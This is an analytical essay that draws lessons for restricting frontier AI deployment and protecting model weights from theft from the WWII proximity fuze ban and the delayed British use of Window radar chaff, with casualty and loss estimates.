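# Limiting where powerful AI is deployed to reduce theft and leakage: what military secrecy teaches

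## Why would anyone hold back a working secret?

Armed forces have often kept a new device out of places where an enemy could take it, copy it or learn how to defeat it. Companies and governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI models, which are among the most capable that exist at the time. Deploying such a model more widely makes it more useful but can also give a thief more ways to reach it.

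The proximity fuze was a working secret that the Allies partly held back during the Second World War. A fuze sets off a shell's charge. Ordinary anti-aircraft shells burst after a time that the gunners had to estimate before firing, but the proximity fuze carried a tiny radio set and burst the shell when an aircraft came close. *The Proximity Fuze*, a chapter of a US Navy history (Howeth, 1963), reports that in 1943 about a quarter of the Navy's 5-inch anti-aircraft rounds had the new fuze, and that those rounds accounted for 51 percent of the hits on enemy planes. Yet the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, forbade its use anywhere the enemy might recover a dud or a live round. Ships could fire it at sea but not to bombard an enemy-held coast, and armies could not use it at all until the Chiefs began to lift the ban in 1944.

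Test results supported the worry about duds. In two firing trials in 1942, 52 percent and then 70 percent of the fuzes went off near the water as intended. The shells also had a self-destruct mechanism, but if that failed too, a shell fired inland would have left the enemy a fuze to study.

### What an enemy can learn from use

The obvious risk is that the enemy captures the device, works out how it functions (reverse engineering) and builds its own. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed the fuze, lists this among the fears of the US Joint Chiefs. According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, some generals of the Army Air Forces, including their chief, Hap Arnold, had advised against pursuing the fuze at all, partly because they feared that the enemy would discover its secrets and use them against the Allies.

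Even with a perfect specimen, an enemy would still have had to work out how to manufacture the fuze in quantity. Its parts had to survive an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity, and the American team had five companies work on vacuum tubes that could withstand it. All five produced designs rugged enough for a working fuze, but one never got past laboratory quantities, despite two years of heavy spending on pilot production lines. Another never made more than 4,000 tubes a day, while the main supplier reached 260,000.

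An enemy needs much less to develop a countermeasure, meaning any equipment or tactic that reduces a device's effect. A rough idea of how the device works may be enough. Since the fuze reacted to radio waves reflected from its target, a false signal could in principle set it off early. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, a page on a hobbyists' history site, describes an American jammer, built within two weeks, that burst the shells about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. The page is weak evidence for the exact figures, but better sources confirm that commanders took jamming seriously. Johns Hopkins APL cites the risk of jamming as one reason the fuze was held back from the Atlantic and the Mediterranean for about six months. Planners expected Germany to have direction-finding and radio countermeasures equipment at strategic points along those coasts. A listening station there would not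 need a captured dud if shells were transmitting within range.

Using a secret weapon can also reveal that such a weapon is possible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, argued that this was the one secret about the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept. He thought scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already about "fifty per cent" of the way to it, though he meant this as a figure of speech, and he expected other countries to need only a few years. The news must help a rival more if the rival had doubted that the weapon could be built. German engineers were already trying to build proximity fuzes, so a rumour of an Allied one would have told them little about where to look. Proof that one worked might still have won their project more people and money, because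 experts had long thought such a fuze unattainable.

Restricting where a weapon is used protects against some of these losses better than others. Keeping dud shells off enemy ground defends well against copying and less well against jamming, and it does almost nothing to hide the improvement in Allied gunners' accuracy.

### Losses that need no use at all

Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet spy who inspected military plants for the US Army's Signal Corps, stole a proximity fuze from the Emerson radio company and gave it to his Soviet handler as a Christmas present in 1944 (Usdin, 2005, *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*). Limits on where gunners could fire the fuze would not have stopped him, because he took it from a factory. Two engineers in his ring, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, copied more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programmes, according to one of their Soviet case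 officers. The army had tried to split secret designs among separate institutions, but mass production required people who understood how the pieces fitted together, and Barr and Sarant had such jobs.

Information about the atomic bomb leaked before the first one fell on Japan in August 1945. According to the FBI's history, *The Atom Spy Case*, the courier Harry Gold collected espionage material that June from David Greenglass, a soldier the army had posted to the Los Alamos laboratory.

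Even buying parts can reveal a secret project. In August 1940, American officials learned that two of the largest American electronics manufacturers were supplying Britain with thousands of vacuum tubes and photoelectric cells. They guessed that the British were working on a proximity fuze, and a British mission confirmed it the next month.

Limiting deployment can remove only the risk that deployment adds. Johns Hopkins APL estimates that a million people took part in the American effort to develop, make and use the fuze, and any of them could have leaked the secret. If a spy is likely to deliver a secret anyway, keeping it off the battlefield does little to protect it.

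### What there is to steal in an AI model

Most of what a frontier model can do comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest models' weights already filled terabytes of storage in 2024. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, explains why a thief would want them above all else. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and whoever steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but the weights themselves may reveal it. The thief also needs computing power for inference (running the trained model to produce outputs), which RAND put at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. An enemy who captured a fuze had to manufacture copies before they could hurt anyone, whereas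 a thief can run stolen weights as they are, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

A thief can steal the techniques and know-how for building and training models without taking a model itself. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call these methods algorithmic insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Terabytes of weights take time to move, and a developer can watch for the traffic, but a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, or appear on a screen that a visitor sees. Customers who use a model do not normally see any of this, so keeping customers away does little to protect it. The danger is closer to theft by an insider, like Rosenberg in the factory, than to an enemy recovering a dud from a field.

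Deployment means making a model available for use, and it takes several forms:

- The developer runs the model in data centres under its control and offers it through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which customers send requests and receive outputs. The weights stay put.
- The developer places a copy in a partner's or a customer's data centre. Where the other organisation runs the model independently, RAND calls this on-premises deployment, and the weights then sit on machines that somebody else looks after.
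- Only the developer's staff use the model, which RAND calls internal deployment.

Some developers go further and publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. RAND observes that guarding any particular copy is then pointless.

A developer that offers a model through an API doesn't give customers the weights, but a rival can train its own model on the outputs to acquire some of the same abilities, a practice known as distillation. Customers also expect the service to be online at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate the machines that hold the weights from the internet. Using the model only internally avoids much of this exposure but doesn't make the model safe from theft. RAND counts 38 kinds of attack that could help a thief reach the weights, and several of them, such as bribing an employee or planting a job candidate, work just as well on a model that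 no customer has ever used.

RAND also defined five security levels for protecting weights, each matched to more capable attackers. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. SL3 is meant to hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND writes only that a system at this level "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand them, not that it "likely" would. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Developers cannot use the scale alone to determine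 which level a given model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since proposed a parallel set of five levels for methods.

### What a restriction can limit

Banning a device outright and using it everywhere are the two extremes. Between them, whoever controls a secret can limit five things:

- Place, or where the thing may operate. Ships could fire the fuze over open water but not at an enemy coast, and a developer can run a model in its own data centres while refusing to install it elsewhere.
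- Time, or how soon each theatre or market receives it. The Mediterranean got the fuze months after the Pacific, and a developer can use a model in-house before selling it.
- Version, or which form goes out. A developer can sell a smaller model and keep the strongest one for its staff, much as an arms exporter can sell a plainer radar than its own air force flies.
- Users, or who may have it. In the spring of 1941 the order of priority for the fuze was the US Navy, the British Navy, the US Army and the British Army.
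- Hardware, or what surrounds the secret, so that possession yields less. Fuzed shells carried a self-destruct mechanism. For models at SL4, RAND lists hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights.

In practice these limits overlap. Giving the fuze to the two navies first restricted who could use it, but this worked largely by restricting where it was used, since a dud fired from a ship usually sinks. One kind of limit can also replace another. A self-destruct mechanism that never failed would have removed most of the reason to ban the fuze over land. The same substitution comes up with AI. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that tighter software and hardware interfaces to the weights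 could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

### Protection gained and use forgone

Any of these limits is worthwhile only when the protection gained exceeds the use forgone. Protection depends on how much the limit lowers the chance of losing the secret, what a rival would do with it, and how long the secret would have lasted anyway. Wiener thought that the spread of any scientific secret was only a matter of time, and that a decade was a long time in this game. If he was right, a restriction only delays the spread, and the delay has value only if the owner makes use of it.

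The loss from not using a secret is easy to see when bombers get through, but harder to see when researchers duplicate each other's work. Wiener describes a type of equation he had helped to solve that came up in three wartime projects at different levels of secrecy. None of the three could learn from the others, so each had to find the result for itself. He estimated the time lost at six months to a year, and probably much more. He argued that an enemy would have had to make considerable use of the work to do as much harm as the duplication did.

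Both the risk of exposing a secret weapon and the danger of going without it change over time. When German flying bombs began to fall on London in June 1944, the Combined Chiefs reluctantly agreed to let anti-aircraft batteries in England fire shells with the proximity fuze. The Germans could still learn as much from a dud as they could have the year before, but going without the fuze had become more dangerous.

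## What did the ban on firing proximity fuzes over land cost, and what did it protect?

A shell with a proximity fuze broadcast a steady radio signal as it flew, using its metal body as the aerial. An aircraft ahead reflected part of the signal, and because the two were getting closer, the reflection came back at a slightly higher frequency than the original. The two waves combined into a much slower ripple, as two piano strings slightly out of tune produce a beat. In the versions for bombs and rockets, the ripple ran at a few hundred cycles a second, according to *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a short history from NIST, the US standards agency that developed those versions. The ripple grew stronger as the shell approached the aircraft. Within about 70 feet, once amplified, it was strong enough to trip a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that worked as a switch. The switch released stored electricity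 into a detonator, and the shell burst.

The aerial also helped the shell burst where its fragments were most likely to hit the target. A shell throws most of its fragments out to the sides, and an aerial of that shape is most sensitive in the same direction. Wartime documents in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* describe how the designers adjusted the amplifier to time the burst correctly.

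All of this fitted into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle, and a dud would have left it intact for the enemy to recover. A single cracked tube could stop a fuze working while everything else inside stayed sound. An engineer examining such a dud could have worked out the frequency needed to jam the fuzes and seen how the Americans had set glass tubes in wax and plastic so that they survived being fired. Even at the end of the war, only 70 to 80 percent of new fuzes worked properly. Some of the rest burst too early and left only fragments, but others would have landed whole when the self-destruct mechanism also failed.

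The idea of a proximity fuze was already known in several countries. Inventors there held patents on proximity devices, and according to captured documents, German work ran from the early 1930s until the end of the war in Europe. The British had promising designs for bombs and rockets but thought nobody could make a fuze in wartime that would survive being fired from a gun. Only the Americans had a fuze that worked after firing and that factories could mass-produce, and an enemy who recovered a dud would have learned which parts to make.

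### Who wanted the ban, and who went without

The fuze went from sea trials to combat in five months. In August 1942 the cruiser USS Cleveland tested it against radio-controlled target planes over Chesapeake Bay. Howeth, who was serving aboard, recalled that the trials were scheduled for two days, but four proximity bursts destroyed all three available planes early on the first. By mid-November about 5,000 fuzed rounds were ready in California for the Pacific. On 5 January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena fired some of them at Japanese dive bombers off Guadalcanal and shot one down with its second salvo.

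According to the military history writer Kevin Allen, the Army Air Forces did the most to keep the Combined Chiefs' ban in force. Their bombers flew over Germany in large formations, which would have made excellent targets for the fuze. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the wartime US research office, described the fear that Germany might copy a recovered dud in time to shoot down the American and British bomber fleets, or might pass the design to Japan. When a ship's dud landed on Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to find it. A similar fear of copying led Germany to hold back Window, foil strips that fill a radar screen with false echoes.

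General Ben Lear, who commanded the US Army Ground Forces, pressed for the fuze to be released for use over land. His troops had to fight without it, while the Navy could fire it over the open sea throughout the ban. The airmen worried mainly about facing a German copy. The services with the most to fear from a leak therefore gave up little to prevent one.

For most of 1943 the ban had little effect even on the ground forces, because no proximity fuze existed that their guns could fire. The first naval model was too big for howitzer shells and too hard to make in the numbers an army would need. A smaller one passed its tests by September 1943, and production for the American and British armies began that November. Unused fuzes then accumulated. By Baxter's figures, American factories made 8.3 million proximity fuzes in 1944, about five million of them for the US Army, which was not allowed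 to fire them over land for most of that year.

According to the Naval Historical Center's documents, planners deliberately stockpiled the fuzes so they could use them together when a good moment came. A large reserve helps because once the enemy has one, the owner has limited time before a copy or countermeasure appears, and can do more in that time with millions of fuzes than with thousands.

The ban may have been broken as early as November 1943. According to an essay on NavWeaps, an enthusiasts' site about naval weapons, two American destroyers fired some proximity-fuzed shells that month at Japanese positions on the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. The essayist credits the air bursts with preventing a counterattack that would probably have overrun the Marines on the beach. If that is right, the episode is a powerful argument against the ban, but the claim depends on a guess about what the Japanese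 garrison would otherwise have done.

### What the fuze was worth at sea

The Navy's results give the best idea of what anti-aircraft gunners on land were missing. Howeth reports that proximity-fuzed rounds were credited with 51 percent of the hits in 1943, although they numbered about 9,100 against 27,200 time-fuzed rounds. Since the time-fuzed rounds made the other 49 percent, the proximity fuze got 3.1 times as many hits per round. Postwar Navy analysts who went through action reports also arrived at about three to one.

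Nobody randomly assigned the two kinds of round to ships or targets in this comparison. The first shipment went to the ships most likely to see action, which may have differed from the rest in their crews and radar. Crews also fired both kinds at the same target. About half of the Helena's shells on 5 January were ordinary ones, according to WW2DB, so observers had to judge which shell had brought down a plane that fell among several bursts.

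The proximity fuze's advantage depended heavily on the kind of attack. Between October 1944 and March 1945, the fast carrier groups' 5-inch guns needed about 1,000 time-fuzed rounds to bring down a kamikaze, a pilot trying to crash into a ship, but only 200 proximity-fuzed ones. Against other attackers, they needed 1,000 time-fuzed rounds or 550 proximity-fuzed ones. A kamikaze approached so fast that a time setting was out of date almost as soon as the gunner had made it. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, gave these numbers to NavWeaps as some of the better ones available, but warned against relying heavily on any of them.

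Ralph Baldwin, one of the fuze's developers, put the ratio higher, at six to one. He estimated that time fuzes would have destroyed only 46 of the 278 aircraft that proximity fire shot down late in the war. The ordnance specialist Will Jurens thought Baldwin had assumed that 70 percent of the fuzes worked. If only half had worked, which the Navy would still have accepted, Jurens put the ratio nearer four to one. The fuze was clearly better than what it replaced, but estimates of the improvement range from less than double to perhaps sixfold.

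Anti-aircraft batteries on land would have gained something similar if they had had as many targets, but German bombers had become scarcer by the time the army models were ready. In 1944 the Combined Chiefs cleared the fuze to defend the artificial harbours off Normandy and the port of Cherbourg, but the air attacks they expected never came.

### The flying bombs

The V-1, a pilotless aircraft carrying about a ton of explosive, was a better target. It flew at 350 miles an hour or more but could not dodge. According to Howeth, the Combined Chiefs relented once V-1s were falling on London in June 1944. Preparations began much earlier in Baxter's account. Allied intelligence learned of the weapon in the autumn of 1943, and engineers hung a full-size mock-up between two towers in New Mexico to check that it would trigger the fuze. A shipment of fuzes reached England three months before the first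 V-1 did.

The guns played a minor part at first. In the second week of July commanders began massing them on the Channel coast, where duds and early bursts would not endanger civilians, and gave the fighters separate zones over the sea in front of the guns and inland behind them. The batteries had two other new American devices, the SCR-584 radar, which tracked the bomb, and the M-9 predictor, an electrical computer that worked out where to aim. Baxter thought it impossible to divide the credit among the radar, the predictor and the fuze, since gunners used all three together and none would have done as well alone.

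The share of engaged bombs that the guns destroyed rose from 24 percent to 79 percent, but the histories differ on when the count starts. Howeth assigns the 24 percent to the first week of the attacks, which would suggest that the rise compares the defence before and after the fuze. Baxter gives weekly figures of 24, 46, 67 and 79 percent for the last four weeks of an 80-day campaign. When those four weeks began, the guns had been moving to the coast for about three weeks. WW2DB also gives the 24 percent as a result achieved with the fuze. Baxter's account is more specific, and if he is right, the fuze was already in use throughout the rise. Practice, better coordination and a growing supply of fuzes may have contributed to the rise. There is no figure for the same guns without the fuze.

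On the last day of heavy launches, radar picked up 104 bombs, and only four reached London. Howeth counts the other hundred as destroyed. Baxter credits the defenses with 84 (68 to guns, 14 to fighters and two to barrage balloons) and says the other 16 never reached the coast.

Secrecy probably did little to weaken the defence in this campaign. Even without it, inland batteries could not have used the fuze freely, because duds and early bursts would have endangered the people they were defending. Most duds fired from the coast fell into the Channel, where German agents could not recover them.

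The ban more likely caused real losses at Antwerp. That autumn Germany turned its V-1s on the port, which the Allies needed for supplies and had to defend over land. The Combined Chiefs did not approve firing over land until 25 October. One anti-aircraft unit there then destroyed 48 of the first 75 V-1s it met, according to WW2DB. Howeth writes that the early damage threatened to close the port, but he links it to the time the Allies took to move their guns. The ban's share of the harm is therefore unclear.

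### The howitzers in the Ardennes

The Army wanted the fuze mainly for its howitzers. A shell that bursts above a trench hits men whom a burst on the ground would miss, but gunners had always struggled to time air bursts accurately. The proximity fuze used a signal reflected from the ground to trigger the burst, so shells burst at the same height over a hill as over a valley, even in fog or darkness. Tests suggested that the fuze could make long-range howitzer fire against troops ten times as effective.

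According to Baxter, the Allies estimated the shortest time in which Germany or Japan could copy the fuze before agreeing to its general release. The Combined Chiefs then chose a date in late December 1944, but brought it forward to 16 December because of the German attack through the Ardennes, a forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg. Allen describes a less orderly release, in which an artillery colonel named Axelson used the shells without permission on the first morning of the attack, and the last restrictions ended on 21 December, two days after the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, asked for clearance.

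Howeth called the results devastating. General George Patton wrote on 29 December that one concentration of fire had caught a German battalion trying to cross the Sauer River and killed 702 men. Allen mentions estimates, some as early as 23 December, that proximity-fuzed rounds killed up to 2,000 German soldiers.

Hugh Cole, however, called postwar claims that the fuze had helped to halt the German advance "grossly exaggerated" in the US Army's official history of the battle, whose closing chapter is online as the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*. The Army had fuzes for about 210,000 artillery rounds on the Continent that December, but most of these rounds were anti-aircraft ammunition. On 16 December only a few field artillery battalions in the First Army had any proximity-fuzed shells, and very few had ever fired them. Gunners used the shells only a few times before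 the Allied counterattack in early January, usually at night or in bad weather, when they could not see well enough to adjust ordinary time fuzes.

Cole's account of the battle as a whole deserves more weight than Patton's, because Cole had looked at who held the ammunition and when they fired it, while Patton was writing to thank the Army's chief of ordnance. Patton's report of the Sauer crossing may still be accurate, since one well-placed barrage can kill hundreds of men without deciding a campaign.

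If few gunners fired the fuze in December, we can't tell from the Ardennes how much harm the ban had done all year. The battle does suggest that permission alone was not enough to bring the fuze into wide use. The 210,000 rounds equaled about 4 percent of the Army's fuzes from 1944, and the crews who received them had little experience with them. An earlier release might also have taken months to make much difference.

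The ban itself helps explain why so few crews were familiar with the fuze. The Army had tried to prepare them. Colonel H. S. Morton toured the commands in Europe describing the fuze to any officer who would listen, though Johns Hopkins APL says some undoubtedly took it for another gimmick. If battalions had been allowed to fire it over land from the spring of 1944, they could have built up stocks and practiced with it before the winter. The tenfold gain from the tests is still a poor guide to what they would have achieved, because it applied to long-range fire against troops, and howitzers had many other jobs. The fuze also endangered the side firing it, since some shells burst early over friendly troops and any of them could go off near a spotter plane. People probably did die because of the ban between the spring and December of 1944, but these records are too thin to estimate how many.

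### What German forces captured

Accounts differ on what the Germans recovered. According to Invention & Technology, they gathered fragments during the Ardennes fighting but could not piece them together before the war ended. The NavWeaps essay says they recovered duds, with the same result. Allen cites an American intelligence report that German commanders were offering a reward for an intact fuze.

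In the most dramatic version, from WW2DB, German troops captured an ammunition dump with 20,000 proximity fuzes, but their engineers did not recognise them because they had concluded that no such device could survive being fired from a gun. The Americans could not count on this mistake, so they quickly built 200 jammers and installed them in bombers in England. The story is hard to reconcile with the reward, and 20,000 fuzes would have been nearly a tenth of the stock on the whole Continent by Cole's count.

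In none of these versions did the Germans copy the fuze, and a Navy report from the end of the war noted that enemy countermeasures had not yet appeared. This is only weak evidence that the fear was groundless, because Germany surrendered less than five months after the general release, and the Americans had needed about 25 months to go from starting the project to regular production. German engineers with a specimen could have skipped some of that work, but they would still have had to learn to make the tubes in quantity, which several American suppliers had failed to do.

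A fuze lost on Sicily in the summer of 1943 would have been far more dangerous than one lost in the autumn of 1944. German engineers would have had up to 22 months to work on it before the war ended. If they had copied it within a year, Allied bombers would have faced it in the summer of 1944. The ban therefore gave the most protection in 1943, when the ground forces also had the least to gain from using the fuzes. By the autumn of 1944, the armies had large numbers of fuzes and Germany was running out of time to copy one, so the case for allowing their use over land had become much stronger.

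The Combined Chiefs may have judged the risk of jamming without the best evidence. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, had commissioned the jammer that set the fuzes off thousands of feet too early. According to WW2DB, he kept the jammer's success even more secret than the fuze because he believed the military would never use a weapon so easy to defeat.

### A fuze leaves by the factory

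The working fuze that Julius Rosenberg stole from the Emerson factory reached his Soviet handler within days of the end of the ban. The Combined Chiefs had designed the ban to keep the fuze from Germany and Japan, and the Soviet Union was an ally, so the theft did not defeat the ban's purpose. But a German agent in Rosenberg's job could have stolen a fuze the same way.

Only senior people at the key companies knew the basic facts about the fuze, and few subcontractors knew what their parts were for. Marines guarded the fuzes on trains, and when a transport ship reached port, nobody could leave it until the authorities had accounted for every fuze on board. Dividing up the knowledge made it hard for any one worker to describe the whole device, but it gave much less protection against someone who could carry off a finished one. There were also many places to steal from. Baxter reports that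 at the peak, 300 companies with 2,000 plants were making nearly two million fuzes a month.

The fuze's principle stayed secret for only nine more months. In September 1945 Britain's Ministry of Supply announced that the fuze was a British invention, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand explained how the echo of its radio signal set off the shell, as in Papers Past's *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*. But American officials kept the standards bureau's full engineering account of its fuzes for bombs, rockets and mortar shells secret until 1960, more than fifteen years after Rosenberg had handed over a finished fuze.

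## What happens when both sides hold the same secret?

Unlike the proximity fuze, Window was a secret Germany didn't need to steal, because German engineers had already invented the same radar-blinding foil strips, which they called Düppel. For more than a year, both air forces knew how to blind the other's radar but held back for fear that the other would do the same. British bombers began dropping the strips in July 1943.

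A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo from an aircraft. A metal strip half as long as the wave resonates with it and returns a strong echo for its weight. In February 1942, British raiders captured a German Würzburg radar on the French coast. The Würzburg used waves of about 53 centimetres, so the British made strips 27 centimetres long, from black paper backed with aluminium foil, and packed them in one-pound bundles. Each bundle opened in the air into a drifting cloud. When hundreds of bombers dropped them, false echoes filled the screen, and the operator could hardly tell which echoes came from aircraft.

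German night defence depended on radar at almost every step. A controller on the ground followed one bomber on his screen and guided one fighter towards it by radio until the fighter's own radar picked up the target. Radar also aimed many of the guns and searchlights.

The strips were also far easier to copy than a fuze. The first night of use would reveal the whole design, because anyone who picked up a strip in a field had the complete device and could tell from its length which wavelength it was meant for.

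### The British argument

The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They had considered its effect on Britain's own defences, but mainly on anti-aircraft guns, whose radar then worked on a frequency the strips would barely affect. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips might blind the radar in British night fighters. After he met the air minister and Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, in early May, the British postponed Window until they could investigate the risk.

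The timing gave his warning some force. *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, describes the German raids that had begun on 23 April against lightly defended old cities such as Exeter, Bath, Norwich and York. On the night of 3 May, fire gutted much of central Exeter.

The secret was badly kept. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the official history of the bombing campaign, reports that Window had come so close to entering service that airmen gossiped about it, and that the *Daily Mirror* printed a cartoon inspired by it. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 an intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle. Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, thought this settled the case for using Window at once.

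Sholto Douglas, who led Fighter Command, still feared what German strips would do to his night fighters. He attended the meeting on 4 November about whether to use Window, but Tizard did not. Harris sent his deputy, who suggested that Bomber Command was already swamping the German defences by sending 300 or more aircraft an hour over the target. Those present postponed Window again. Webster and Frankland found Harris's apparent indifference hard to explain, since he later wrote that by 1942 he had been certain the time had come to take the risk.

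Bomber Command's losses eventually changed the argument. In March 1943 the Air Staff attributed 70 percent of the bombers lost to enemy action to night fighters and 30 percent to guns. It thought radar had guided the attacker in about half of the losses to night fighters and two-thirds of the losses to guns. It concluded that Window could save 35 percent of the aircraft being shot down, or 1.7 for every 100 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The 35 percent matches the radar-guided losses to night fighters alone, and adding those to guns would have brought it to 55. Webster and Frankland observed that even the lower figure was optimistic, because it assumed that fighters and guns deprived of radar would hit nothing.

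A conference on 2 April recommended using Window from 1 May. Its members also learned that the strips in production were too few and the wrong size, and that an automatic launcher was eighteen months away. The Chiefs of Staff then delayed Window until after the invasion of Sicily. Cherwell, who was coming round to its use, also advised against endangering Allied plans in the Mediterranean.

Between 1 April and 14 July, Bomber Command lost 858 aircraft, while the Germans appeared to have lost 27 bombers. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, working from slightly different totals, thought Window might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. The Chiefs of Staff put the British saving at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Because 286 is exactly a third of 858, it appears to be the earlier forecast applied to the latest losses rather than separate evidence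 that the forecast was right.

The final meeting took place on 15 July. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, feared another ordeal for people who had been through the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, and wanted to take the matter to the War Cabinet. Portal replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill called the question too technical for the Cabinet and accepted responsibility himself. Bomber Command could use Window from 23 July.

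Portal had good grounds for his description. In the spring the Air Ministry had assumed that Germany could send 150 to 200 long-range bombers against England in one maximum effort, but by June it had halved that estimate. In early March German crews set out for London with about 100 tons of bombs, but only 12 tons hit the city. British night fighters had also improved. Their newer radars used wavelengths of only a few centimetres, and the British expected them to still work if Germany dropped strips of its own.

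### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, each under orders to drop one bundle of Window a minute. British listeners heard confusion among the German controllers and pilots, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 percent, failed to return. The loss rate in the previous six heavy attacks on the city was 6.1 percent, which would have meant losing 48 aircraft. Window may therefore have saved about 36 that night. An estimate made for the Air Staff a few days later was 78, but the loss rates quoted in it do not support that number.

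Bomber Command went back three times in the next nine nights, and lost 2.2, 3.5 and 4 percent of its aircraft. Thunderstorms made the last raid more dangerous, and losses usually rose anyway when bombers attacked the same city repeatedly. Over the four raids the loss was 2.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in the spring campaign against the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. Lower losses also allowed the bombers to keep returning to the city until they had devastated it, killing more than 40,000 civilians.

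German controllers began to adapt by the second raid. They stopped trying to follow individual bombers and instead broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole stream, leaving pilots to find targets by eye. Other fighters gathered over the city under attack and looked for bombers against the glow of fires and searchlights. Hajo Herrmann, a former bomber pilot, came up with this method, called Wild Boar, and had been testing it before Window appeared, according to Canada's official history of its air force.

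One of its volumes quotes a radar operator who flew a Wild Boar mission over Berlin that August. His crew shot down two bombers, and he said radar had nothing to do with it. They saw about twenty more in a short time. Crews used to working alone disliked the crowded sky, but the method worked. A week later German aircraft were dropping bright parachute flares above the bombers to light them up. Some fighters also came to carry a receiver that detected the bombers' ground-mapping radar.

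Bomber Command used Window throughout three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 3 September, but lost 123 of 1,719 aircraft, or 7.2 percent. Berlin was farther away than Hamburg and heavily defended, so comparing the two loss rates doesn't show by itself how much Window's effect had declined. The Government of Canada's history reports that Norman Bottomley, the deputy chief of the Air Staff, nevertheless warned that jamming could not sustain the night offensive if the German fighter force kept growing.

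Losses that winter showed he was right. In 35 major raids from mid-November 1943 to the end of March 1944, 1,047 bombers failed to return, or 5.2 percent. Bomber Command lost 78 in a raid on Leipzig in February. On 30 March it sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 94, nearly 12 percent, though poor planning and clear skies contributed to the losses along with the German defences. The route ran straight for almost 250 miles, past two beacons where night fighters were known to gather. In April, Harris told the Air Ministry that his tactical innovations were "practically exhausted" and asked for night fighters to support his bombers.

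### Düppel over Britain

Germany responded much as Cherwell had feared. After seeing the British strips in July, the Luftwaffe dropped its own on a raid against Britain on 7 October 1943. They were 80 centimetres long, a length suited to jamming radars with a wavelength of about 1.6 metres but not the newest British sets.

The effect was small. German bombers were performing so badly by then that an extra burden on the defences could not be decisive, according to *The Dwindling Threat*. The Germans tried again on a larger scale from January to May 1944. On the first night they flew 447 sorties against London, and 32 of the roughly 268 tons of bombs that fell on Britain hit the capital, according to *The 'Baby Blitz'*, an appendix to the same official history. Monthly losses ran from 5 to about 10 percent of sorties, as bad as Bomber Command's over Germany that winter. Memorial Flight Club's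 *Operation Steinbock* puts the Luftwaffe's total losses at 329 aircraft, most of them to night fighters.

The Luftwaffe might have lost even more without Düppel, and the strips did deceive Allied radar in a raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943. But it had too few bombers and experienced crews to exploit them over Britain.

Düppel would probably have done somewhat more harm in the spring of 1942, during the raids on the old cities, because the German crews were more effective then. But the strips would not have given Germany more aircraft, and Germany dropped only about 6,500 tons of bombs on Britain in all of 1942, roughly as much as in one month of the winter of 1940 to 1941. Britain's defences also relied heavily on balloons, which kept bombers too high to aim well and did not need radar.

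### What the delay cost

Multiplying the sorties flown while Window was unused by the number of bombers it would have saved per sortie gives a rough estimate of how many bombers it could have saved in total. 429sqn.ca's web page *Startegic Air Offensive (Germany)* gives monthly totals, copied second-hand from a later volume of the official history. From May 1942 to June 1943, Bomber Command flew 56,112 sorties and lost 2,617 aircraft, including crashes but excluding minelaying.

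The number of aircraft Window saved per sortie is uncertain. The Air Staff's forecast of 1.7 per 100 sorties is a reasonable upper estimate, since the loss rate in the four Hamburg raids was about that far below the Ruhr rate, and later raids showed a smaller improvement. A lower estimate is 0.6 per 100 sorties, because the loss rate in major raids on Germany fell from 4.7 percent in the Ruhr campaign to 4.1 percent between late July and mid-November 1943. This could understate the benefit, because many of the later targets lay deeper in Germany, and Webster and Frankland thought losses would have risen without Window. But many of those targets also had weaker gun defences than the Ruhr, so the estimate could instead be too high.

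The number of bombers saved also depends on how long the effect would have lasted. The table gives that number if Window had started in May 1942 and worked for only four months, about as long as losses stayed down in 1943, or for all fourteen months.

| Bombers saved per 100 sorties | Effect lasts four months (14,671 sorties) | Effect lasts fourteen months (56,112 sorties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 88 | 337 |
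| 1.7 | 249 | 954 |

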